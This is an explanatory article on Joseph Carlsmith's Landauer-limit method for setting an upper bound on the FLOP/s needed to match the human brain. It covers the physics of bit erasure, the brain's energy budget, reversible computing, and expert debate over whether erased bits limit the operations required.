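# The limit method: bounding the brain's computation with the Landauer limit

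## What is the limit method, and how does it arrive at its number?

The limit method sets an upper limit on the computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. It divides the power the brain runs on, about 20 watts, by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. The result, about 7e21 (7 × 10^21), is the most bits the brain could erase in a second. A further argument, much less certain than the division, turns this limit on erased bits into a limit on the operations a computer would have to perform.

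Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out the method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measures computing power in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform cognitive tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

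Showing that an amount of computation would suffice doesn't show that it is needed. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the task to working out how many bricks a bridge takes by studying the only existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer builder might use far fewer.

Open Philanthropy wanted an answer because it funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and which grants make sense depends partly on when such AI might arrive. Earlier forecasters, notably Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had looked for the year in which available hardware would equal the brain. Machine learning produces software through training, which means running the system many times, so the compute needed to run a brain-sized system affects the compute needed to create one. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's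 Go-playing program, played about 5 million games against itself in training. This link helps answer the standard objection to hardware-based forecasts, which is that AI needs software as well. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was building a forecast on the link, and estimates of the brain's FLOP/s were among its main inputs.

Carlsmith tried four methods of estimating the brain's computation. In the mechanistic method, which he relies on most, he adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its task performance. In the functional method, he takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already do, and scales up the FLOP/s those systems use to the whole brain. The limit method combines the brain's energy budget with a physical law. The communication method, which he only sketches, uses the rate at which parts of the brain exchange information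 as evidence about the brain's computational capacity.

The limit method is attractive because it needs so little neuroscience. The mechanistic and functional methods both depend on judgements about what neurons are doing, and those judgements could be badly wrong. The brain's energy budget, which the limit method uses, is much easier to measure. But the choice of physical law matters, because many physical limits are far too loose to help. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5e50 operations per second, with a memory that "looks like a thermonuclear explosion". Carlsmith uses Landauer's principle instead.

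### Why erasing a bit costs energy

A system's entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements the system could be in. In a computer's memory, a stored 0 corresponds to an enormous set of arrangements of atoms and charges that we treat as the same, and so does a stored 1. If a memory cell is equally likely to hold either, that uncertainty adds k ln 2 to its entropy.

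Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible logical state and removes the k ln 2 of entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so entropy elsewhere must rise by at least that much. For a while, the entropy can go into details of the machine's atoms that carry no information. But their capacity is finite and a brain computes without pause for decades, so the entropy must eventually go into the surroundings.

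The physicist Jess Riedel, whose views appear in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy, meaning the energy a body must absorb for each unit by which its entropy rises. Surroundings at temperature T that take in k ln 2 of entropy must therefore take in kT ln 2 of energy. This quantity, about 0.69 kT, is the Landauer limit. The derivation doesn't depend on what the memory is made of, so one can apply the limit to a brain even though nobody fully understands how it works.

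Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that computing machines inevitably contain devices whose output doesn't determine their input, and that each use of such a device generates heat, "typically of the order of kT for each irreversible function". His formula assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, as David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*. Physicists have since derived a generalised bound. For surroundings at one temperature, it is kT times the drop in entropy (in natural-logarithm units, without the k), whatever the states and their odds.

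Suppose, for example, that a memory cell already holds 0 nine times out of ten. Its entropy is 0.9 ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 ln(1/0.1), or about 0.33, so resetting it dissipates at least 0.33 kT rather than 0.69 kT. For this reason, a "bit erasure" in the limit method means a one-bit drop in the uncertainty over logical states. Resetting this cell counts as a little under half an erasure, so a machine full of such cells could perform more resets per second than the maximum number of bit erasures per second.

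Wolpert also distinguishes the minimum energy that Landauer's limit requires for erasure from the energy a device wastes. An ideal device could erase bits in a thermodynamically reversible way, creating no net entropy, and one could in principle recover the energy. Any real device permanently loses additional energy. These losses reduce the number of erasures that a fixed power supply can support, so leaving them out makes the estimate higher, which is acceptable for an upper bound.

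The principle has passed direct tests. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a one-bit memory made from a silica bead, two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam switches between two spots ten thousand times a second, creating two wells that can hold the bead, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells exceeds 8 kT, and the bead would take about 3,000 seconds to cross it unaided. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards the 0 well, and then raised the barrier again. They ran each version of the procedure a few hundred times and calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path.

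Quick erasures released more heat than the limit. As the experimenters slowed the procedure down, the average heat settled at kT ln 2. They measured only the heat from the drag and relied on a calculation that the other contributions average to zero. The bead also finished in the correct well at most about 95% of the time. Later experiments make these weaknesses less worrying. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), a review by Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, covers several of them, including one that confirmed the principle at the level of a single atom.

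Carlsmith's endnotes discuss some remaining disputes about Landauer's principle. One is whether it can defend the second law of thermodynamics against Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. This doesn't affect the limit method, which assumes the second law. More relevantly, López-Suárez and colleagues reported in 2016 a device that discarded information while dissipating arbitrarily little energy. They said they were not questioning the energy required to reset a memory, and a critic, Kish, argued that they had overlooked the main loss, the energy that charges the device's input electrode. The philosopher of physics David Wallace told Carlsmith that most physicists accept the principle.

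### The calculation

With k = 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin and a body temperature of 310 kelvin (37 °C), the sum runs as follows:

- kT = 1.38e-23 × 310 = 4.28e-21 joules
- kT ln 2 = 4.28e-21 × 0.693 = 2.97e-21 joules per bit erased
- 20 joules per second ÷ 2.97e-21 joules = 6.7e21 bit erasures per second

Carlsmith rounds the energy to 3e-21 joules and the result to 7e21. His interview notes give the figure as roughly 1e22, the same number rounded to a power of ten.

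The brain's power consumption is the least certain input to the bound. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found lie between 10 and 20 watts. One based on oxygen uptake gives about 12 watts, and another based on the metabolic rate of brain tissue gives 14.6. The 20-watt figure comes from a rule of thumb that the brain uses a fifth of the body's roughly 100 watts. The highest estimate Carlsmith found is Ralph Merkle's 25 watts, of which Merkle assumed only 10 went to computation.

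Some of this spread comes from differences in what is counted. In *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020) calculate 9.6 watts from the brain's glucose consumption. They count only the energy that ends up in ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the energy cells use, which is 1,235 of the 2,801 kilojoules released by burning a mole of glucose. Counting all 2,801 would give about 22 watts. The lower figure is arguably better for this purpose, since the cell's machinery runs on ATP and the rest has already become heat, but 20 watts is the cautious choice for a ceiling.

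Brain cells also spend energy on upkeep, such as making proteins and fats and rearranging their internal scaffolding, which isn't computation in any obvious sense. Carlsmith cites estimates that upkeep takes 40% of the energy used by the whole brain and 25% of that used by the grey matter of the cortex, though the researchers who report the 40% call it quite uncertain. One could also deduct the energy spent carrying signals from place to place. Electrical impulses along nerve fibres take about 17% of the energy used in grey matter.

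The choice of temperature hardly matters. A colder environment would lower the minimum energy for each erasure, and a person outdoors in winter has a warm brain in cold air. But Riedel argues that the relevant temperature is that of the skull and blood, because the brain can only push entropy out through them. A cold reservoir inside the brain would soon warm up, and there isn't one anyway. To use the outside air directly, the brain would have to do something very exotic, such as coupling to cold objects outside the body by electromagnetic waves. Even then, room-temperature air would raise the result by only 6%. Raising it tenfold would take surroundings at 31 kelvin.

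| Assumption | Bit erasures per second |
|---|---|
| 20 W at 310 K (the starting point) | 6.7e21 |
| 25 W | 8.4e21 |
| 10 W | 3.4e21 |
| 20 W, less 25% for upkeep | 5.1e21 |
| 20 W, less 40% for upkeep | 4.0e21 |
| 20 W, with air at 20 °C as the surroundings | 7.1e21 |
| 10 W, less 40% for upkeep and 17% for nerve impulses | 1.4e21 |

The last row applies every deduction at once. It is crude because it mixes whole-brain and grey-matter figures, but it is still within a factor of five of the starting point. No plausible choice of inputs changes the answer by an order of magnitude, and most of the corrections lower it.

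### Sandberg's higher figure

Anders Sandberg had done the same division four years earlier and got a result more than twice as large. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), he divides 20 watts by 1.3e-21 joules, which he gives as the Landauer limit at body temperature, and reports a maximum of 1.6e22 irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith attributes the mismatch to the energy per bit in his endnote 593, where he says that the two values differ by about a factor of two and that he isn't sure why.

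The endnote is right about where the discrepancy arises, and the error is Sandberg's. At 310 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.97e-21 joules; it would be 1.3e-21 only at about 136 kelvin, or −137 °C. Sandberg states the formula correctly, with the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), but probably used the base-10 logarithm (0.301) in the calculation. That would give 1.29e-21 joules per bit. Dividing 20 watts by this value gives 1.55e22, which rounds to Sandberg's 1.6e22, whereas dividing by his rounded 1.3e-21 gives 1.54e22, which would round to 1.5e22. The slip would therefore explain both of his numbers, and the true discrepancy would be a factor of 2.3.

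The mistake carries through to Sandberg's next calculations. He divides the ceiling among 100 billion neurons, each with about 8,000 synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another), and gets 20 million operations per second per synapse. The corrected figure is about 8.4 million. He then compares his figure with the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed to simulate each synapse using the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed model of a nerve cell's electrical behaviour. His ceiling is only 16.6 times higher, which he finds surprisingly close. With the correct value for kT ln 2, it is about 7 times higher.

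### Is the division legitimate?

Wolpert raises a more basic difficulty. The generalised bound applies to drops in entropy, and the brain's entropy does not drop much over any long stretch, because the brain is an open system near a steady state, taking in new inputs all the time. Multiplying kT by the change in its entropy between breakfast and dinner would give a minimum energy of almost nothing. The bound has to be applied to the drop at each step of a computation. Adding up those drops properly would require knowing what the steps are, and Wolpert's view is that we are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes.

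He also cautions that the brain contains more than one heat bath, so a single T is a simplification. Its bits are also correlated over long distances, which lowers the minimum energy needed to erase them. If two bits always agree, they hold one bit of uncertainty between them, so erasing both can take as little as kT ln 2 of energy. He thinks a rigorous version of the calculation would take a large research project.

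Carlsmith's calculation is still exactly right in a simplified picture where the brain performs one computation at a time. New input raises the entropy, the computation lowers it again, and the brain dissipates at least kT ln 2 for each bit of that reduction. At 20 watts, the brain can then remove at most 7e21 bits of entropy per second. The real brain performs many computations at once, so this is a toy model, and it is an open question whether its answer would hold in a full treatment. Riedel is "very convinced" that the brain can erase no more than about 1e22 bits per second. Wolpert is more guarded and calls the calculation a legitimate first pass, a back-of-the-envelope bound that a popular science magazine might publish but no physics journal would. He does think it puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes that replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 1e22 FLOP/s.

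## Does a ceiling on erased bits put a ceiling on the FLOP/s needed?

A ceiling on erased bits would put a ceiling on the FLOP/s needed if the brain performed ordinary FLOPs. When a conventional computer adds 58 and 23, it keeps the result, 81, but no record of the two numbers it added. More generally, an operation that takes two n-bit numbers and keeps only an n-bit result erases about n bits. Each FLOP therefore erases at least one bit, so a brain that performed ordinary FLOPs and could erase at most 7e21 bits per second could perform at most 7e21 FLOP/s. A computer with 7e21 FLOP/s would then be enough to match it.

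One erased bit per FLOP is a very low estimate, and more realistic estimates lower the ceiling. Carlsmith considers operations on 8-bit numbers, which erase 8 bits each if one counts only the difference between input and output. That allows about 1e21 operations per second. But a digital multiplier also erases bits in its intermediate steps. It works much like long multiplication on paper, forming the product of every pair of digits and adding up the columns, and its small internal circuits keep overwriting their contents. Hänninen and colleagues, in a 2011 paper that Carlsmith cites, estimate that the most efficient design erases 8n² bits when multiplying n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. The ceiling is then about 1e19. Actual chips erase even more, because they lose roughly one bit whenever a transistor switches, and an 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors.

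| Bits erased per operation | Division | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the most lenient case) | 7e21 ÷ 1 | 7e21 |
| 4 (4-bit numbers, counting only inputs and output) | 7e21 ÷ 4 | 1.8e21 |
| 8 (8-bit numbers, counting only inputs and output) | 7e21 ÷ 8 | 8.8e20, or about 1e21 |
| 128 (4-bit digital multiplier, 8 × 4²) | 7e21 ÷ 128 | 5.5e19 |
| 512 (8-bit digital multiplier, 8 × 8²) | 7e21 ÷ 512 | 1.4e19, or about 1e19 |
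| 3,000 (8-bit multiplier, each transistor switching once) | 7e21 ÷ 3,000 | 2.3e18 |

The lower rows depend on how engineers build digital multipliers, and those designs are a poor guide to the brain. Analog circuits, which represent numbers as continuous currents or voltages, can multiply two 8-bit quantities with 4 to 8 transistors. They can add two currents by joining wires, while a digital adder needs about 240 transistors. Carlsmith therefore gives little weight to the 1e19 figure.

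### Bricks, mortar and steel

Even the top row assumes that the brain's operations resemble FLOPs, and a sound upper bound can't take that for granted. The brain has some causal structure that lets it perform tasks. Landauer's principle limits how many bits that structure can erase, but it doesn't fix how many FLOPs a computer would need to do the same tasks. What matters is the size of this ratio:

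required FLOP/s ÷ bit erasures per second in the brain

If at most one FLOP is needed per erased bit, the limit of 7e21 erasures per second also limits the FLOP/s needed to 7e21. If as many as 1,000 FLOPs could be needed per erased bit, the ceiling would be 7e24 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with another version of his bridge analogy, in which bricks stand for FLOPs, mortar for bit erasures, and steel girders for whatever kind of operation the brain uses. Suppose that every brick needs a pound of mortar, and that the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. If it is steel, the limit on mortar doesn't show how many bricks are enough, because a steel girder might need very little mortar and replace many bricks. To work out the number of bricks from the amount of mortar, one would have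 to know how much mortar each girder needs and how many bricks would replace it.

### Computing without erasing

The theory of computers that erase almost no bits is well developed. An operation is logically reversible if one can always work out its input from its output. Such an operation erases no bits, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it. Addition becomes reversible if the machine keeps one of the inputs. For example, the machine turns the pair (58, 23) into (58, 81), and subtraction recovers the 23. Multiplication can be made reversible in the same way if the machine stores the full product and the input it keeps isn't zero.

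David Wallace gave Carlsmith a more striking example, which is factoring a number that is the product of two primes. The factors of 15, 3 and 5, are enough to recover 15, so no information has to be erased. Yet factoring a large number would take a great many FLOPs. Riedel also mentions factoring, but as a task that involves a very large number of erasures, because the operations vastly outnumber the input bits and ordinary operations are irreversible. Both points are correct, because the erasures come from the operations normally used to factor a number and not from the task itself. The number of erasures therefore depends on the kind of operations the machine is built from.

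In principle, any computation can use only reversible steps. The obvious way to do this is to save intermediate results, but these accumulate, and clearing them would require the erasures that the reversible steps avoided. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to clear them without erasing anything. The machine runs the computation forwards, saving whatever it needs to make each step reversible, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the computation backwards, which turns the saved results back into blank memory one step at a time and leaves only the original input and the copied answer.

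Running everything twice roughly doubles the time, and the saved results can take up a lot of memory. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory in exchange for more time, by working in stages and undoing earlier ones to free their memory for reuse. If the ordinary computation takes time T and memory S, a reversible machine can do it in time proportional to T^(1+ε) with memory proportional to S log T, where ε is any positive number, however small. Alternatively, it can take time proportional to T with memory proportional to S·T^ε. Riedel puts the slowdown at no more than two or three times. Frank is more cautious in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), where he says that researchers have done very little work on these overheads. He knows of some cases with no overhead, such as simulating a physical system that is itself reversible.

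If the overheads are this small, a brain built from good enough reversible parts could perform far more than 7e21 operations per second while erasing few bits. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, concludes in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020) that the energy needed to erase bits can't by itself set an upper bound on the FLOP/s required.

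### Does resetting the machine cancel the saving?

Wolpert argues that reversible computing doesn't get around the Landauer limit for a machine that has to be reused. He told Open Philanthropy that preparing the machine for the next problem means erasing the old input and everything stored along the way, which "wipes out any energy savings". He is clearly right about a single addition, because keeping the 58 avoids erasing bits only until the machine needs that memory for something else.

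Riedel replied, in his discussions with Open Philanthropy, that most interesting computations use far more intermediate memory than their inputs and outputs do. Suppose a problem has a 1,000-bit input and a 1,000-bit answer, and takes a billion steps. A conventional machine that erases one bit per step erases a billion bits. A machine using Bennett's method takes two or three billion steps and then has about 2,000 bits to clear.

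Wolpert's published argument is narrower than his remark in the interview. In the full endnotes that Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith quotes 2019 papers in which Wolpert accepts that Bennett's method gets rid of the intermediate results, leaving only the answer, a copy of the input and some control bits to reset. Wolpert then says it isn't clear that the reversible circuit can have a lower Landauer cost than an ideal device that turns inputs into outputs all at once.

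Wolpert's *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) divides the entropy that a computing device releases to its surroundings into three parts. The Landauer cost depends only on which outputs go with which inputs and on how likely each input is. The mismatch cost arises when the input probabilities differ from those that suit the device best, and it can be higher or lower for reversible circuits. The third part is any further waste in the physical process.

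On this accounting, a reversible circuit may never dissipate less energy than the Landauer limit for the overall mapping from inputs to outputs, but that limit doesn't grow with the number of steps in between. For an all-at-once factoring device, it would be zero, apart from the energy needed to clear the device's memory for the next problem. So even if Wolpert's published argument is right, it doesn't restore the link between operations and erasures that the limit method needs.

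*Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018) warns against counting the same reset twice. If an analysis counts the reinitialising of some memory against one circuit, it shouldn't count it against another as well. In a brain, where the output of one stage is the input to the next, counting a separate reset for every stage could easily overstate the total.

Riedel's condition probably holds for the brain. Carlsmith quotes an estimate that each eye sends about 20 million bits per second down the optic nerve. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that between 2e13 and 6e14 spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send) pass through the brain's synapses every second. That is at least half a million synaptic events for each bit arriving from the eyes. The comparison is crude and leaves out the other senses, but even if they carried as much as vision does, the intermediate work would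 still be much larger than the input. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle the dispute, noting only that if Wolpert is right, the argument from erasures to FLOPs looks stronger.

### The two premises

Since physics alone doesn't fix the ratio, Carlsmith looks for other reasons to think that it is at most 1. Two premises would be enough, and he attaches a "probably" to each:

1. A minimal, computationally useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
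2. One FLOP is enough to capture what matters about such an operation, on average.

The argument can still hold if some of these premises fail, because it depends only on the ratio of FLOPs to erased bits. For example, an operation that takes 50 FLOPs to reproduce doesn't undermine the argument if it erases 100 bits.

Riedel supports the first premise by pointing out that the programs people write are full of irreversible steps, with a few exceptions such as Fourier transforms. But this is weak evidence about the brain, because programmers have no reason to avoid erasing bits. As Riedel says, conventional computers dissipate thousands of kT per operation, so saving 0.69 kT on each bit would be pointless. One could argue that evolution was in the same position, and would not have taken on the overheads of reversible computing unless the brain's hardware was already extremely efficient. Christiano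 objects that this treats erasing as the default. If evolution had useful reversible parts to work with, brains may have relied on them from the start.

Riedel also argues from perception. When a rock flies at your head, trillions of photons scatter off it towards your eyes, and your brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, which means discarding a lot of information. But the estimate that each retina sends out 20 million bits per second comes with an estimate that it takes in 36 billion, so two retinas discard only about 7e10 bits per second, a hundred-billionth of the 7e21 ceiling. The brain also has to discard each bit of input only once, however many operations it performs in the meantime. So the rock example is good evidence that the brain erases bits, but very little evidence that it erases one per operation.

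In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, then a professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, says he expects computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation. Based on his understanding of simple operations on small amounts of information, he doesn't think systems generally do a lot of complicated things with one bit before erasing it and moving on to the next. He accepts that one can transform an image in very complicated ways without erasing anything, but expects this to raise the required compute only by a small factor. If the factor were three, the ceiling would rise to about 2e22.

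Christiano's counterexample suggests how the factor could be much larger. Most of the computation in artificial neural networks consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices. For a list of 1,000 numbers and a square matrix, that takes a million multiplications and almost a million additions. If the matrix is unitary, which means roughly that it rotates the list without stretching it, one can recover the original list by rotating it back, so in principle the operation erases nothing. Christiano says that unitary matrices are just as useful for deep learning as general ones. If proteins could carry out such multiplications directly, a brain could do about two million FLOPs' worth of work without erasing a bit. If it then threw away the whole result, at 8 bits per number, it would erase 8,000 bits, or about one for every 250 FLOPs.

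Kaplan doesn't think unitary matrices are a helpful example of what the brain could be doing, and Christiano doesn't claim that proteins can do this. Christiano argues that Landauer's principle can't rule it out, but he thinks there is a case against it on other grounds. He expects specialists in physics, chemistry and computer engineering to find it extremely unlikely that the brain erases less than one bit per useful FLOP, and says that doing so would make the brain qualitatively more impressive than any other biological machinery we know of.

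The second premise holds by a wide margin if the brain's smallest useful operations resemble logic gates, which both Riedel and Frank consider a more natural unit than FLOPs. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. If all four input pairs are equally likely, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.81, so the gate erases about 1.2 bits. A digital FLOP takes hundreds or thousands of transistors, far more than are needed to reproduce one gate. The margin disappears if the brain's operations are analog, since a single physical step might then multiply two continuous quantities. Riedel's support depends on a digital computer being able to simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, though he would be shocked if it couldn't. Wolpert is less sure about overheads, and warns that the brain's biochemistry may directly implement operations that are hard to simulate in silicon.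 But his warning is about emulating the brain, and Carlsmith only needs a computer that performs the same tasks.

One could test both premises against particular models of neurons. For instance, in many models a neuron's voltage carries information and returns to a baseline after each spike, which erases that information. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, with thanks to Wallace, anyone who already knows how the brain computes can estimate the required FLOP/s directly. The limit method was attractive because it didn't depend on neuroscience, and the more the argument relies on such models, the less it keeps that advantage.

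Carlsmith finds both premises plausible but doesn't think these arguments are decisive. That seems right, because they rest mostly on intuitions about what computing systems are like, and not everyone shares them. Wallace doubts that Landauer's principle can give an informative bound on FLOP/s. So does Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system and thinks some of the brain's computation might not require erasures. Frank thinks nearly reversible chemical processes might play a part in cognition, although he guesses that they add little to the work of simulating it.

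The ceiling is more likely to hold than the premises, because 7e21 is the most bits the brain could erase per second, and the true number is probably far lower. Kaplan compares using this limit to estimate the brain's computation with using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. If the brain actually erases 1e17 bits per second, for example, it could take up to 70,000 FLOPs per erased bit before the required FLOP/s exceeded 7e21. At that rate of erasure, Christiano's 250 FLOPs per erased bit would violate the premises, but the required FLOP/s would still be below the ceiling. The actual margin depends on how much energy the brain's hardware uses for each operation.

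## How close does the brain come to the Landauer limit?

The parts of the brain that scientists understand use far more than 0.69 kT for each useful operation. Carlsmith uses this fact in a second argument for the ceiling, which he calls the hardware argument. It replaces the premise that a useful operation erases at least one bit with the premise that it dissipates at least 0.69 kT. The new premise is easier to satisfy, because an operation that erases nothing can still dissipate that much energy if the hardware is inefficient. Under this premise, a 20-watt brain performs at most 7e21 operations per second, so 7e21 FLOP/s is enough to match it if one FLOP is enough to reproduce each operation.

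Using less than 0.69 kT per operation requires both logically reversible steps and hardware that is close to thermodynamically reversible, and nobody knows how to build a useful computer like that. Christiano explains part of the difficulty in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020). An ordinary computer can use energy to force a component into whatever state the next step needs, but a reversible computer can't, so its computation has to work with the state that every relevant component is already in. Carlsmith calculates that the V100, a chip widely used for AI when he wrote, uses about a billion times 0.69 kT on each FLOP.

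### What neurons spend

A typical spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, according to a 2003 estimate by Peter Lennie that Carlsmith cites. At 25 kT per molecule, that is 6e10 kT. Wolpert describes the spike as very complicated machinery for passing on a single bit and expects it to be very far from the theoretical limits of efficiency.

Spikes would exceed the ceiling only if reproducing the effects of one took more than 6e10 ÷ 0.69, or about 9e10, FLOPs. The higher of Carlsmith's two main budgets in the mechanistic method is 100 FLOPs each time a spike crosses a synapse. With 8,000 synapses per neuron, that is 800,000 FLOPs per spike, about 1/100,000 of the ceiling.

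Carlsmith also cites Laughlin and colleagues, who reported in 1998 that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit they "observe". He isn't sure what observing a bit means here, so the range is only a rough guide. Riedel adds that the nerves that signal a leg to kick, which is a simple message, use much more than 0.69 kT for each bit needed to specify the movement.

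Some general features of the brain also make it a poor candidate for near-reversible computing. Its signals depend on diffusion, which increases entropy as mixing two liquids does. The brain is also warm and noisy, and Kaplan points out that making a signal large enough to stand out from noise produces waste heat. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank contrasts diffusion with engineered signaling, which can use inertia to send signals at the speed of light with very little loss. He sees no sign that biology does anything similar.

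All this evidence concerns mechanisms that neuroscientists already know about. An undiscovered process elsewhere in the cell could be doing useful work so efficiently that it would barely show up in the energy budget. Carlsmith acknowledges this possibility but still considers the evidence for the new premise fairly strong.

### A lower ceiling from ATP

If every useful operation in the brain takes at least one molecule of ATP, the ceiling falls well below 7e21:

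- 25 × 4.28e-21 = 1.07e-19 joules per molecule of ATP
- 20 ÷ 1.07e-19 = 1.9e20 molecules per second
- at one molecule per FLOP, at most 1.9e20 FLOP/s
- at ten molecules per FLOP, at most 1.9e19 FLOP/s

Carlsmith rounds the ATP supply to 2e20 molecules per second, but his summary gives the one-molecule ceiling as 1e20 FLOP/s. Other evidence supports the lower number. Lennie estimates that the cortex consumes 3.4e21 molecules of ATP per minute and accounts for 44% of the brain's energy use, which implies about 1.3e20 molecules per second for the whole brain. Georgiev and colleagues calculated that energy reaches ATP at a rate of 9.6 watts, which would supply about 9e19 molecules per second.

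The ten-molecule minimum comes from Christiano. He would be extremely surprised if the brain got more computational work out of one ATP molecule than engineers get out of one FLOP, and he is very willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of a FLOP. This is an expert's judgement, and no experiment has measured the ratio.

The ATP argument hardly uses Landauer's principle, and Carlsmith says the same of hardware arguments in general. The limit method uses the principle to convert energy into erased bits, but the hardware argument converts energy directly into FLOPs, so 0.69 kT has no special significance in it. Someone who believes that the brain uses at least 0.69 kT per FLOP probably believes, for the same reasons, that it uses at least 25 kT. Carlsmith thinks the 7e21 ceiling is very likely to hold, but mostly because neurons are inefficient, which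 is a fact about biology and doesn't follow from physics.

### Ribosomes and near-reversible chemistry

Some biological machinery is much more efficient than a neuron. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, studied the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order a gene specifies. They treat building a protein as writing a string in a 20-letter alphabet. If all 20 amino acids are equally common in the cell, choosing the right one lowers the entropy by ln 20, so the generalised Landauer bound is about 3 kT per amino acid.

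The ribosome uses four molecules of ATP for each amino acid it adds. Two attach the amino acid to its carrier molecule and two bond it to the growing chain. At 25 kT per molecule, the total is about 100 kT, or 33 times the bound. Kempes and colleagues put the ratio at about 26. They leave out some unavoidable energy use, such as the energy needed to gather free-floating molecules into one place, so the ribosome may be closer to its true minimum than either ratio indicates.

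This shows that evolution can produce molecular machines within about two orders of magnitude of the limit, which weakens any argument that living things are too crude to come close to it. But 100 kT per step is about 140 times the 0.69 kT that the hardware argument requires. If every part of the brain used 100 kT per operation, 20 watts could power about 5e19 operations per second.

Frank suggests some processes that could dissipate less than 0.69 kT per operation. Chemical reactions close to equilibrium, like those that keep conditions inside a cell stable, might contribute to thought while dissipating less than kT per relevant operation. Gradual changes in connection strength might also dissipate less per update than a spike does. He adds that subtle chemical effects could alter the correlations between brain regions or introduce helpful noise. There is no evidence that such effects matter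 to thought, and none that rules them out. Frank expects their effect to be small and leans weakly towards thinking that a digital model of thought could leave them out, but he isn't a neuroscientist and wouldn't bet on it with confidence.

### Estimates for the whole brain

Estimates of the brain's distance from the Landauer limit range from a factor of about 1.3 to a factor of about 10¹¹. Most of the disagreement is about how many operations the brain performs, since its power consumption is known to within a factor of about two.

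Sandberg gets the largest distance from the Landauer limit by estimating how much information the brain's activity loses. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially, so a measurement of the system's state becomes less useful for predicting its later states. The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy measures how fast this information is lost. Monteforte and Wolf calculated it in 2010 for networks of a simple model neuron and found a loss of about one bit per neuron per spike. At that rate, a brain with 100 billion neurons, each firing about once a second, loses 1e11 bits per second. Erasing that many bits each second takes at least 3e-10 watts, while the brain uses 20 watts.

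This calculation treats each spike as a single yes-or-no decision and ignores everything that happens inside the neuron. Sandberg instead compares synapses with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which puts the brain only about 7 times above the limit once his value for kT ln 2 is corrected. He counts every FLOP in a detailed simulation as if the synapse had performed it. He also mentions a simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich that needs 13 FLOPs where Hodgkin-Huxley needs 1,200. Using that model would put the brain about 650 times above the limit.

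William Levy and Victoria Calvert attribute 0.17 watts to computation in the human cortex and 4.6 watts to communication, a ratio of about 27. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, a study of how the visual cortex encodes images, cites a ratio of 35. With only 0.17 watts available for erasing bits, the cortex could erase at most 5.7e19 per second. This ceiling is much lower, but it holds only if none of the processes counted as communication also compute. The limit method avoids that assumption by using the full 20 watts.

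### The claim that the brain is 1.26 times the limit

Ma and Guo (2025) place the brain closest to the limit, in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They model the brain as nested spheres of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of electrical activity, and derive a storage capacity of 7.48e18 bytes. They assume that the brain works through its entire memory every 50 milliseconds and that each FLOP takes up three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output, which gives 6.24e18 FLOP/s. If each FLOP erases 128 bits, the Landauer minimum at body temperature is 2.37 watts. They put the brain's actual power for computing and communication at 3 watts, 1.26 times the minimum.

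The storage capacity depends on Ma and Guo's extraordinary assumption that the model can distinguish moments one Planck time apart (5.4e-44 seconds), which they describe as the physical limit. At that resolution, the timing of an event within a 20-millisecond window carries 138 bits. At a resolution of one picosecond it would carry 34 bits, and at one millisecond about 4. They concede that the real limits of biological timing are unknown.

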